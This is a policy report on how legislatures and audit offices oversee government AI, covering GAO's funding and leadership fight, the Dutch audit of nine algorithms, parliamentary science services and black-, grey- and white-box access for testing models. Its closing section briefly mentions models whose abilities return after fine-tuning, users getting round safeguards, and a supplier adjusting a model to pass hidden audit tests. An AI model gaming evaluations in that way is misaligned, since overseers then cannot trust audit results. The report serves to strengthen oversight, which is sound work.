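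The administration also argues more broadly that GAO has no authority over the executive because it belongs to the legislative branch. The Supreme Court's decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) gives this argument some support. The Court held that the comptroller general cannot exercise executive power because Congress can remove the comptroller general from office. GAO therefore cannot order an agency to spend money or switch off an AI system.

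This is a good reason for an agency to decline a recommendation, but a much weaker one for withholding records. Reading an agency's files does not give GAO control of its programme, and a statute requires the agency to provide them. Trump himself signed the 2017 amendment that strengthened GAO's right to sue for records.

Russell Vought, the director of OMB, has also accused GAO of basing its legal opinions on "whether Democrats are in the White House". Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, considered the cancellation of the $810 million illegal, as GAO did.

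### A budget that Congress sets every year

Vought added that Congress had recently tried to cut GAO's budget because the agency was partisan. Whether or not that charge is fair, the attempt shows how annual funding can weaken an auditor's independence, since a majority angered by its findings can cut its budget the following year.

The House bill that would have cut GAO's budget by about half in 2025 did not become law. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee proposed another cut, of 25 per cent. Heller (2026) reports in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* that the committee's bill would also have barred the comptroller general from suing under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 without specific authorisation from Congress. The draft that Senate Republicans released in November omits that restriction and would give GAO $860 million, nearly 6 per cent more than in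 fiscal 2026.

These figures put the 2026 budget at roughly $812 million, so the House committee's cut would leave about $609 million. If GAO cut its staff of about 3,000 in proportion, it would lose about 750 employees. The current stopgap funding law expires on December 11, 2026, and Congress must agree on a new budget or pass another stopgap by then.

Congress has so far rejected the deepest cuts to GAO, but the House's proposals each spring to shrink the agency may still discourage AI specialists, who can earn more elsewhere, from applying.

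### Choosing the next comptroller general

A comptroller general serves a single 15-year term, longer than any president can stay in office, and so does not need to please anyone to be reappointed. The president cannot dismiss the comptroller general, but Congress can, either by impeachment or, on specified grounds such as neglect of duty, by a joint resolution, which the president could veto.

These protections make the initial appointment very important. When the post falls vacant, a commission of ten congressional leaders and committee members from both parties is supposed to send the president at least three names. The president then nominates someone, and the Senate votes on the nominee. Gene Dodaro took the job in 2010 after a year-long search with 13 interviews, and the Senate confirmed the appointment unanimously. Dodaro retired at the end of 2025, and Orice Brown has been GAO's acting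 head since then.

On November 16, 2026, before the commission had met, Trump nominated Eric Ueland to head GAO. Ueland is OMB's deputy director for management and works for Vought. Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, calls the choice of a senior OMB official unprecedented. Dodaro and David Walker, another former comptroller general, wrote that the law requires the commission to send the president a list of candidates, and that they were shocked to learn Paul had asked for candidates to come to him instead.

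James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was less sure it had followed its spirit. The law requires a congressional commission to suggest names, but it is less clear that the president must choose one of them. If Lankford is right, Congress is partly to blame, because its commission never produced a list.

Ueland has relevant experience, including four years as Republican staff director of the Senate Budget Committee. At the hearing, he promised to be impartial and argued that experience at OMB would be an advantage (Bracken 2026, *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*). That promise carries some weight because the term is long and Trump could not dismiss him for breaking with the White House.

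Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that GAO had repeatedly found OMB in breach of the impoundment law, and said that OMB was refusing to cooperate with GAO's audits. As comptroller general, Ueland would have to decide whether to sue agencies for records that Vought, his former boss, could certify as exempt. He might remain in office until late 2041, even if members came to regret the appointment.

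The appointment matters even if Ueland is completely fair, because an audit helps members only if they trust it. In a letter opposing how the administration chose Ueland, 540 former GAO employees warned that members who consider GAO's leadership partisan will find its evidence easy to dismiss.

Distrust from either party can affect a vote. Suppose some members accept Vought's charge and conclude that GAO wrongly flags 20 per cent of sound systems, twice the figure in the earlier audit example. An adverse finding then raises their estimate of the chance of failure to 31 per cent instead of 47 per cent. They vote to keep the system because 31 per cent is below their 40 per cent threshold.

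Members of the other party may suspect that a comptroller general from the White House holds back three-quarters of the bad news. They would still believe an adverse finding, but a clean audit would lower their estimate of the chance of a problem only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent. If they trusted the office, it would fall to about 2 per cent. A comptroller general whom both parties helped to choose would be less exposed to such suspicion.

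Paul's committee approved Ueland 8–7 on December 1, with every Democrat opposed. The full Senate has not voted. According to Heckman's *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (2026), Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, is keeping Ueland out of the group of nominees the Senate plans to confirm in a single vote. Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026) quotes a report that Tillis objects to the selection process, not to Ueland personally. On December 4 Tillis again refused to speed up the nomination, according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026). The Senate could still consider Ueland separately, but Democrats take control of Congress in January, and any nomination still pending when this Congress ends goes back to the president.

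## How national audit offices examine algorithms

European audit offices had a shared method for examining algorithms before the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its framework. According to the AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020), the offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom released a joint guide for public auditors in November 2020. The National Audit Office of Norway's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* lists an update in 2023. The joint guide covers machine learning, in which a computer works out rules from past examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

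The five offices drew on their experience with ordinary software audits, pilot audits of AI and scientific research to write their guide, according to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from Germany's Bundesrechnungshof. The guide included a catalogue for auditors to work through. It also advised them to check the surrounding computer systems because, as the INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* explains, a model is rarely a separate product. Britain's National Audit Office had little to use the guide on at first because it was not finding many machine learning models in the government decisions it audited, according to its *How to audit artificial intelligence models*.

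### From choosing a system to reporting on it

An audit office can examine only a few algorithms a year, and the way it chooses them limits what it can conclude. A random sample would show how common faults are across government. Choosing the systems most likely to harm people will probably uncover more faults, but if six of nine such systems are faulty, it does not follow that two-thirds of all government algorithms are.

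For the disability claims system, the auditors would then ask for the purchase contract, the model's code, the data the company trained it on, and a log of every decision and the model version that made it. They would also ask for a list of everyone who can change the code. An unrecorded change could alter who receives benefits, and nobody could later work out what had happened.

The auditors next look for errors. Suppose the system refused 30,000 claims last year, and experienced officers do a blind re-check of a random 400. If they overturn 60, about 15 per cent of the system's refusals are wrong. Because this estimate comes from a sample, the true figure could plausibly be between 11 and 19 per cent. The auditors would need a second sample, of approvals, to find people the system paid by mistake.

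Auditors can learn almost nothing about small groups from a sample of 400. In the earlier example, it would include only about four of the 300 refused applicants with a rare illness. To test for unequal treatment, the auditors would have to check that group separately, and they would find that 100 of the 300 refusals were wrong, more than twice the average rate. Comparing refusal rates would not be enough to show this, because one group may contain fewer people who qualify.

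Algorithms that select people for fraud checks need a different test. An agency that investigates only the people its algorithm flags will not learn whom the algorithm misses, and it will find the most fraud where it checks most. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) recommends random sampling to reduce the risks of this kind of profiling.

The auditors can also try to reproduce the company's results. They would run the model again on old claims, and any decision that differed from the log would mean the agency was wrong about its model, its data or its records. They would check that the company had calculated its 96 per cent figure on claims that were not in the model's training data. They would also look for training data that becomes available only after a decision. A note from an appeal hearing, for example, would make the model look accurate in tests but would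 be missing from every new claim.

Before publishing, the auditors send their findings to the agency, which can correct mistakes or supply missing documents. Their report to parliament should give the error rate, the uncertainty around it and any tests they could not carry out, because members may have to weigh the errors against the cost of withdrawing the system.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

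The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) followed only some of these steps. The court began with the inventory it had made for *Understanding algorithms* (2021), where it also developed its audit criteria. It added candidates from press reports, the national ombudsman and its own audit teams. It then chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that it thought agencies were most likely to be misusing, across different policy areas and types of technology. It considered only algorithms in current use, so it dropped two early candidates that agencies had already switched off.

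The full report in Dutch, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), sets out the criteria, which cover governance, the model and its data, privacy and IT management, with ethical questions in all four areas. Auditors asked, for example, whether an organisation had set a purpose for its algorithm, whether it checked for bias and whether it collected more personal data than it needed.

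Each organisation had to explain how it controlled each risk and supply documents to prove it. At least two auditors rated every control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They assumed an ineffective control left a high risk unless the context or another safeguard reduced that risk. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important point.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main problems |
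|---|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Finds the right address for traffic fines | Passed | None |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Passed | None |
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed | None |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Sorts applications for COVID-19 business support by risk | Failed | IT management, including staff access |
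| Benefits department | Helps decide on rent allowance | Failed | IT management, including staff access |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | Failed | IT management, including staff access |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed | No bias check or privacy assessment, unnecessary data, weak IT management |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | Outsourced without clear agreements, weak IT management |
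| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed | Outsourced without clear agreements, no privacy assessment, weak IT management |

The identity office knew the least about its algorithm. Its contract with the supplier had no clear terms about the algorithm, and the office did not know which features of a photo the software used. It therefore could not check whether the software was judging photos correctly or rejecting people of some nationalities more often.

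The police system predicts crime partly from past records. If officers once patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily, they would have recorded more crime there, and the system might keep sending them back. The police had not checked for this. The government later answered that the records come mainly from crimes that citizens report, which would reduce the problem but not rule it out.

The court saw most of the models and could explain in outline how they worked, but it based its ratings on documents and interviews and did not measure how often the algorithms were wrong. A pass therefore meant that an organisation was managing its risks, not that its algorithm was accurate. The Benefits Intelligence Agency passed, but five months later the government admitted to the lower house of parliament that it had no figures on whether the agency's alerts were correct (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen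 en antwoorden*, 2022).

Of the nine algorithms, the four that made some decisions automatically were fairly simple, and the two technically complex ones only helped officials decide. The disability claims system would be harder to audit than any of them, because it is a complex model that also makes the decision.

### Why all six stayed in use

Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digital affairs, asked departments whether they could responsibly keep using the six failing algorithms while fixing them. The departments' and agencies' own information, security and privacy officers gave most of the answers, and all six algorithms stayed in use.

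The Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022), the interior ministry's reply to the court, gives their reasons. The enterprise agency argued that stopping would leave some businesses hit by the pandemic without support or facing long uncertainty. The identity office warned that stopping could cause trouble at borders for people with substandard photos. It added that nobody had complained about the algorithm, but an applicant could hardly tell whether the software rejected one nationality more often than another.

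Others argued that their algorithms could do little harm. The police said that theirs made predictions about neighbourhoods, not individuals, and that the court had applied the wrong privacy law. The Social Insurance Bank said that its algorithm followed simple rules and that an official reviewed every refusal.

Both arguments raise the threshold for withdrawal in the earlier calculation. The agencies may have been right, but nobody had estimated the chance that any of the algorithms was failing. In 2021 the lower house had passed a motion calling on the government to stop using discriminatory algorithms. The court could not rule out bias in some of the nine algorithms because most of the organisations had not checked for it, so members could not tell whether their motion applied to them.

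The audit led to fixes. The identity office carried out the missing privacy assessment, and its supplier may no longer change the algorithm without the office's knowledge. The police began blocking some data on arrival instead of removing it later.

The Netherlands Court of Audit called the replies from the police and the migration directorate particularly worrying in its announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The justice minister disagreed that the police were resisting, and pointed out that the court had rated 23 of their safeguards as effective. A parliamentary committee had the audit on its agenda in February 2023, nine months after publication, along with a long list of other documents. In the same parliamentary year, a member of the Tweede Kamer cited the court's finding about the six algorithms in a proposed motion on access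 to government data.

### Audits since 2024

More recent audits in other countries have mostly examined how governments manage AI. The National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024) reported to parliament that agencies were following ethical principles for AI to varying degrees. More than half of the agencies the office investigated had no experience with AI. The auditors reviewed how agencies managed AI but did not test how accurate the systems were. They took their questions from the joint guide and the Dutch criteria, and asked, for instance, whether agencies reassessed an algorithm's risks at fixed intervals.

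Australia's auditors made the same choice deliberately. The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) describes checking the governance of new technology as a first step. The tax office had 43 AI models in production, and the auditors found its AI governance arrangements only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ATO's AI Governance Falls Short, Audit Reveals*. The tax office accepted all seven recommendations. But the verdict covers the arrangements as a whole, so a member of parliament could not use it to decide which of the 43 models to keep.

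Twelve audit offices, including those of France, Italy, Poland and Switzerland, worked together on EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), which Israel's office coordinated. They compared how well prepared their governments were, using more than 92 questions on subjects such as budgets, security and staff, but did not test individual systems. They found that governments often judged their AI projects by efficiency and gave less attention to service quality, model performance or risk. Five offices had not confirmed that they would publish their own national audits.

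DutchNews (2026) reported in February that inspectors in the Netherlands had found that software the probation service uses to predict reoffending was wrong 20 per cent of the time. The service uses it in about 44,000 cases a year, so that could mean about 8,800 errors a year in reports that judges use in sentencing. A measured error rate is more useful to a parliament than a finding about missing documents. Before ending the system's use, members would still need to know how often probation officers make mistakes without it.

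### Where the method breaks down

Auditors need to know which algorithms the government uses to choose well which ones to examine. In October 2022 a Dutch committee asked for a list of every algorithm the tax authority used, and the government replied that no ministry had a standard list. Two years later the Dutch court of audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer, counted 433 AI systems in use or already tried, 120 of them in regular use, but agencies had entered only 5 per cent in the official register, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The court argued in *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* that parliament needs to know how the government uses AI in order to steer that use.

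The court examines three algorithms a year in its annual audit of government, according to a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that rate, even with a complete register, it would need 40 years to examine the 120 AI systems in regular use. Auditors could at least compare the register with agencies' purchase records, which would show some of the systems that agencies had left out.

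Suppliers' trade secrets caused less trouble in the Dutch audit than one might expect, mainly because organisations had outsourced only two of the nine algorithms. Both of those failed on several points. The court recommended that organisations write terms about the algorithm into the contract when they buy it, then continuously monitor whether the supplier keeps to them. For the disability claims system, these terms could cover the model's code as well as the logs and working copy mentioned earlier. They would help less if the supplier had built its product on another firm's model, because it could not grant access it did not have.

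A model can also change after the audit. The identity office's new rule about supplier changes is one way to deal with this. The office also records which version of the software an official used for each photo, so an auditor can trace a bad decision to the right version. But a good result for one version is only weak evidence that the next will do well. The claims auditors could keep a set of test cases hidden from the company and run it again after each update. If the company saw the cases, it might adjust the model to pass them. The auditors would have to revise the set whenever the law on disability benefit changed.

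General-purpose models are difficult to audit because each one can serve many purposes. The Dutch auditors first asked what an algorithm was for, then whether the organisation measured its performance against that purpose. Suppose the benefits agency uses one commercial chatbot to summarise medical records, draft refusal letters and answer claimants' questions. It might write excellent letters but leave a diagnosis out of one summary in twenty, so auditors would have to test each use separately. Staff may also invent new uses without telling anyone. Because the chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, auditors would need to repeat each test and report how much the answers varied. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand and Hoffmann, 2025) proposes a framework for audit offices that covers such models.

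Governments struggle to recruit people who can do this work. Every country in the twelve-office audit reported a shortage of AI experts. In the Netherlands, only a few local audit offices occasionally examine AI, and councillors doubt that they know enough about it themselves. Sharing methods saves some effort. According to INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, Dutch accountants and IT auditors had wanted to audit algorithms but struggled because they had no method. The court has been working with them.

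Some tests don't need a programmer. Retraining the claims model to reproduce the company's results would take specialists, but re-deciding 400 refusals mainly takes people who know the benefit rules. The audit office could hire some of the claims officers the agency let go.

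## Parliamentary science services and the use legislators make of advice

An audit office can count the disability claims system's mistakes, but legislators will also want to know how similar systems have performed elsewhere and what could replace this one. Several European parliaments have a science service to answer such questions. These services have far fewer staff than a national audit office and mostly review existing research. It is less certain whether legislators act on what they learn, and a few researchers have run experiments to find out.

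### Britain's thirteen-week briefings

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has served both houses of the UK Parliament since 1989. Its head, Oliver Bennett, writes in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (2026) that it has 13 permanent staff, eight of whom work on research. About 30 PhD students a year join them for three months each, funded by outside research bodies. POST's full cost is hard to isolate because Parliament provides its offices and computers. An old, undated comparison, EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, put its direct costs at about £500,000 a year when it had nine staff.

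A board of MPs, members of the House of Lords and outside scientists advises POST on topics. POST's *About our board* lists Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, as a member. Any member of either house can suggest a topic. POST's staff then draw up a shortlist based on how much each study would help members, whether it would arrive in time and whether the parliamentary library already covers the subject. A backbencher worried about the claims system could therefore suggest a study without the support of a committee chair, which a member of Congress usually needed at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). But POST can write only about 30 major briefings a year.

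POST first invites researchers to send in evidence, usually for six to eight weeks. A PhD student and a supervisor then have 13 weeks for the briefing. They read the literature, interview at most 15 people and finish a draft by week eight. Reviewers outside Parliament get ten working days to comment on the draft. They include the relevant government department and anyone the briefing names as a contributor, so the benefits department would see a draft about the claims system, as would the company if it had contributed. The finished briefing can run to 3,600 words, plus a summary, and contains no conclusions or recommendations from POST.

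w4mp's *Are you making the most of POST* (2025) lists two POST publications from early 2025 on AI in mental healthcare, one about ethics and regulation and the other about opportunities and delivery. That July, three members cited POST's research in a debate on generative AI in schools. POST places eight academics in Parliament for three days a week, one of whom specialises in AI.

### Germany's contract with a research institute

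The German parliament, the Bundestag, pays the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) to run its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB). KIT has held the contract since 1990, and KIT's *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023) announced its renewal until 2028. The Bundestag put the office outside its own administration to connect it closely with existing German research. TAB has ten researchers and costs about €2.6 million a year, including payments to its partner institutes (KIT 2023).

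That is roughly half of the $6 million that House Democrats have requested to restart OTA. TAB completed eight full technology assessments and six shorter studies in 2024 and 2025 (TAB, 2026). A revived OTA with 19 staff could therefore produce a useful number of studies, though it would not have the support of a large research institute.

Committees and party groups in the Bundestag propose TAB's topics. A group with one member from each party then prepares every decision by consensus, from choosing a topic to accepting the finished report. Politicians choose what TAB studies but leave the findings to the researchers, a clear separation of political and scientific roles that TAB's head, Armin Grunwald, considers central to the arrangement.

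Consensus makes it harder for a party to call a report biased after its own member has accepted it. It also lets any party, including one that championed the system under study, delay a report. Elections also cause delays. After Germany's early election in 2025, the group did not resume its monthly meetings until September, and it later turned to several finished reports awaiting its approval.

TAB, the German Bundestag's technology assessment office, can work quickly. The usual example is its study of generative AI, which appeared about six months after ChatGPT's launch. The office already had staff and had been scanning for new technologies since 2013. Most of its work is slower. By July 2024, members had chosen twelve topics to fill its programme into 2026, so a topic could wait a year or more for a report. TAB has added shorter studies partly to respond faster.

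One of these shorter studies examines how public agencies analyse data about their own employees. It is the closest of TAB's recent studies to the claims system because it concerns a government using software to judge people. It recommends transparent criteria and early involvement of staff representatives to avoid algorithmic discrimination. In December 2025, TAB presented the responsible committee with another study, on possible gaps in the law on deepfakes. A study of AI in education is due in 2026, and members have commissioned others on AI in local electricity systems and on whether AI and biotechnology together make biological weapons easier to develop.

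TAB and POST have also started using AI in their own research, for example to summarise interviews or sort large amounts of material. German members of parliament asked TAB how it would keep its judgement independent, and in 2025 it published guidelines for its staff. The question will matter more if a service uses a company's model to summarise evidence about that company.

### The European Parliament, France and Austria

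The European Parliament's science service is the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA). Its members, drawn from the parliament's committees, choose the topics. A unit of parliamentary staff manages the studies, and outside contractors write most of them. This gives STOA access to specialists it could not employ permanently, but its staff need to know enough to recognize a weak study.

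At France's parliamentary office for science and technology, OPECST, 18 deputies and 18 senators do the assessments themselves, with help from staff. They hold hearings, visit laboratories and sign the report, which usually makes recommendations. This means at least one member understands the report and wants others to read it, which was often not true of OTA's reports. This approach may also take longer. OPECST published its main report on generative AI in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch.

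A smaller parliament can share another country's experts. Fischer, Gudowsky-Blatakes and colleagues (2025) monitor emerging technologies for the Austrian parliament in *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung*. The report comes from an institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, but five of the ten authors work at the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office.

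| Service | Who chooses the topics | Who does the research | What members receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST (United Kingdom) | POST's staff, with advice from its board | Staff and visiting PhD students | Evidence and points to consider |
| TAB (Germany) | A group with one member from each party | A research institute and its partners | Evidence and policy options |
| STOA (European Parliament) | A panel of members | Mostly outside contractors | Evidence and policy options |
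| OPECST (France) | Leaders or committees of either chamber | Members of parliament, with staff | Conclusions and recommendations |

### What the services cannot find out

None of these services normally tests AI systems. Their researchers read published work, interview people and commission reports from experts. POST, TAB and STOA cannot make a company hand over its records. OPECST is a partial exception. Its members can inspect documents held by French government bodies and, if they run into serious difficulty, ask for the powers of a parliamentary inquiry for up to six months. Those powers cover documents and witnesses, so OPECST would still need someone else to run a model.

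For the disability claims, POST could report within a few months how often similar systems abroad had made mistakes and how other countries had gone back to human officers. It could not check whether 96 per cent of this system's decisions were correct, because only a body with access to the agency's files, such as the audit office, could do that.

A science service could still help members question the company. In the first half of 2025, POST helped members, their staff and parliamentary teams get outside expertise more than 200 times. A committee could ask it to find a statistician to attend the company's testimony and suggest follow-up questions. This takes days instead of months.

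### Counting citations and running experiments

POST tracks its influence partly through citations. Between January and July 2025, 54 parliamentary debates, committee reports and library briefings cited its research. This shows that people in Parliament read the briefings, but a member can cite one without having learned anything from it. Bennett writes that committees mainly use POST's facts to support their own conclusions. Similarly, *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024) found that congressional staff most often use scientific information to defend existing positions rather than to form new ones.

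An experiment can separate the two by giving information to randomly chosen legislators and comparing their actions with those of the others. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, did this with 76 members of the lower house of a US state legislature and 16 bills about military veterans. A staff member of the legislature's bipartisan veterans' caucus privately briefed each member on four randomly chosen bills. The briefings covered the problem, the current law and the cost, and the caucus did not endorse any of the bills.

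The comparison covered 304 member-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without one. Members cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they had heard about in a briefing and 8.1 per cent of the others. The difference of 5.4 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1 to 10 points.

One result bears more directly on revocation. A drafting error had left one bill with a serious flaw, and the briefing on it was critical. Of the members who did not get the briefing, 93 per cent voted for the bill, compared with about 76 per cent of those who did. The percentages in Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), imply that 21 members received the briefing and 16 of them voted for the bill. At the other members' rate, 19 or 20 would have done so. The effect therefore amounts to three or four votes, and Zelizer singled the bill out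 only after the experiment.

The sponsor had also corrected the error by the time of the vote, but members who had heard about it were still less willing to support the bill. Similarly, if the company fixed a fault in the claims system after the audit, members might withdraw a system that now worked. The company might also say it had fixed a fault when it had not. In either case, members would need a second check close to the vote.

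### Brazilian mayors and congressional offices

A larger experiment, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), tracked whether municipalities adopted a policy after their mayors were offered research on it. The researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a 2016 convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders.

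About 32 per cent of the municipalities in the comparison group adopted the policy. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised adoption by 10.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range from roughly zero to 21 points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation raised adoption by only about 4 points on average. A legislature that publishes a good report and hopes members will read it should expect an effect closer to 4 points.

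In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result. Most then moved their estimates towards it, though about a quarter did not change theirs. On average, they did not favour results that confirmed what they believed.

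The officials paid too little attention to the size of a study. Suppose someone's new estimate gives a study a weight of w and their prior belief a weight of 1 − w. Under standard statistical assumptions, the ratio w/(1 − w) should grow in proportion to the number of people in the study. One study in Colombia was 10.9 times as large as one in Jamaica, but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high. An official who gave the smaller study a weight of 20 per cent should have given the larger one 73 per cent, but would have given it about 31 per cent. Legislators comparing a company's test on 40 claims with an audit of 400 might make the same mistake, so the auditors should explain why the larger sample deserves more trust.

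The best-known experiment with Congress tested a service that connected researchers with lawmakers' offices. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, the team behind the service randomly chose which of 96 congressional offices would receive its support on child and family policy. Offices with the support said afterwards that they valued research more for understanding issues, and the bills they introduced made more use of it. The team was evaluating its own programme, and a bill can cite research that its sponsor found only after deciding what to propose. Still, the results suggest that regular contact with researchers can influence the bills congressional offices write as well as the value they say they place on research.

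### From a briefing to a withdrawal

These experiments show that some politicians act on neutral information when someone brings it to them, but are much weaker evidence about a vote to withdraw an AI system. Reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and uncontroversial, which is partly why Hjort and colleagues chose them. Withdrawing the claims system would cost money and delay payments, and members who had supported it would have to admit a mistake.

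The influence of advice also depends on whether anyone opposes it. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in Zelizer's state represented veterans, so the briefings had little organised competition. But the claims company would send people to see the same members in the same week. The legislature was also part-time, with few staff, and had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs some years earlier. The share of veterans' bills that the median member of the lower house cosponsored then fell from 12.5 to 4.7 per cent. Members with so little information of their own may have been unusually easy to influence.

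The briefings also had the most effect on members who already tended to cosponsor the same bills as the sponsor, and almost none on members who were unlikely to support the bill. A report on the claims system's errors might persuade members who already doubted the system without changing its supporters' minds. The two sides would then disagree more, even though both had read the same evidence.

Even a strong response to a briefing may not change the outcome of a vote. If every member had received the critical briefing on the flawed bill and reacted as the 21 did, the bill would still have passed by about three to one. In a legislature split 55 to 45 in favour of renewing the claims system, a shift of the same size would defeat the renewal. But members facing a close vote have usually heard a lot from both sides and made public commitments, so a single briefing would probably move fewer of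 them.

Undecided members are especially important. Suppose that 45 members of a 100-seat legislature are committed to renewal, 40 are committed to withdrawal and 15 have not decided. The evaluators can change the result by persuading 11 of the 15. Meeting privately with each of them would probably achieve more than another long report. All 76 members whom Zelizer's staff member approached agreed to meet, while most of the invited mayors skipped a session at a convention they were already attending.

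### Why good advice arrives late

Politicians' willingness to listen depends partly on how the advice is produced. David Cash and colleagues developed a framework from studies of how science informs environmental and development policy, and the Federation of American Scientists used it to explain OTA's problems. Under this framework, advice has to be credible and legitimate as well as salient. Credible advice rests on sound evidence and argument, and legitimate advice comes from a process that people with opposing interests believe treated them fairly. Recipients judge all three qualities for themselves, so a technically perfect study can still fail.

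Steps that improve one quality often harm another. Suppose the evaluators of the claims system let the company's engineers comment on their draft. The company's supporters in the legislature would find the process fairer, but refused claimants might suspect the engineers had softened the findings. The comments would also add weeks to the work. If the evaluators left the engineers out, they would finish sooner, but the company could complain that it had no chance to correct mistakes.

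Each parliamentary service makes a different compromise. POST avoids conclusions so that every party can trust its briefings, but a member who has to vote on renewal may want a conclusion. TAB's consensus rule protects its reports from charges of partisanship but can delay them. In France, politicians write the reports, so the reports are more likely to address politicians' questions, but opponents may distrust a rival's findings.

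Even where demand for advice is high, delivering it in time is difficult. Bennett cites the first volume of POST's 2017 study of the role of research in the UK Parliament on how hard parliamentary researchers find it to answer members' requests in time. POST and the House of Commons Library are now developing a shorter briefing format that outside experts would help write. California legislators also seem to want more research support. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, interviewees unanimously chose creating and expanding independent research agencies as the most useful and feasible way to get more evidence into health policy. However, legislators who agree to an interview about research are probably keener on it than their colleagues.

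A legislature can avoid some of these trade-offs by starting early. Before anyone knows the results, the company and the claimants' representatives could agree on how to re-check the refusals, which would make the findings fairer and harder to dispute. This takes time, but members know years in advance when the claims law will lapse. POST would need up to eight weeks to collect evidence and 13 to write, so it would have to start by early July to publish a briefing by the beginning of December.

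## Access, staff and computing needed to test advanced AI

Starting early gives evaluators time, but they also need access to the AI model, specialists who know how to test it, and computing power. The audit office can re-check the disability claims system's refusals from the agency's files, but someone has to run the model inside the system to find out why it refuses one group more often or what it would do after an update.

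### What each access level allows

Evaluators with *black-box* access can only send a system questions and read its answers. Outside audits of the leading models mostly relied on this access when Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that it was too little. Some companies wanted to keep evaluators limited to it. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs.

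Evaluators canntry every possible input, so they may miss rare faults. If a system fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n random tests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose the claims system goes badly wrong on one claim in 10,000, because of some unusual combination of answers on the form. An evaluator who submits 1,000 random claims has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault, and would need about 30,000 claims for a 95 per cent chance. A fault that rare may do little harm in a benefits office, but it matters more in a model that millions of people use, especially if someone can learn to trigger it on purpose.

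A commercial AI product also usually combines a model with filters that block some questions and answers, and black-box tests cannot separate their effects. Suppose the claims company had added a filter that sends every refusal of a claimant over 60 to an officer. Black-box tests would show no automatic refusals of older people, even if the model was refusing them for bad reasons, and the fault would reappear if an update removed the filter. Evaluators given a version without safeguards could see the model's own decisions. With a general-purpose model, they could measure what it would do for someone who got round its safeguards.

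*White-box* access lets evaluators see a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its activations (the values it computes while handling a particular input) and its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output). They can use the gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, instead of trying inputs at random. They can look for signs that the claims model infers a claimant's nationality from other details on the form. They can also *fine-tune* the model, or train it a little more, to see whether a harmful ability it seemed to lack comes back.

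*Grey-box* access gives evaluators only some of this, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. Even these probabilities would help evaluators check the claims, because a refusal with a probability of 51 per cent deserves more suspicion than one with a probability of 99 per cent.

Companies worry that anyone with white-box access could copy a valuable model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets evaluators run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights. They also suggest secure rooms and legal penalties for leaks, which other industries already use.

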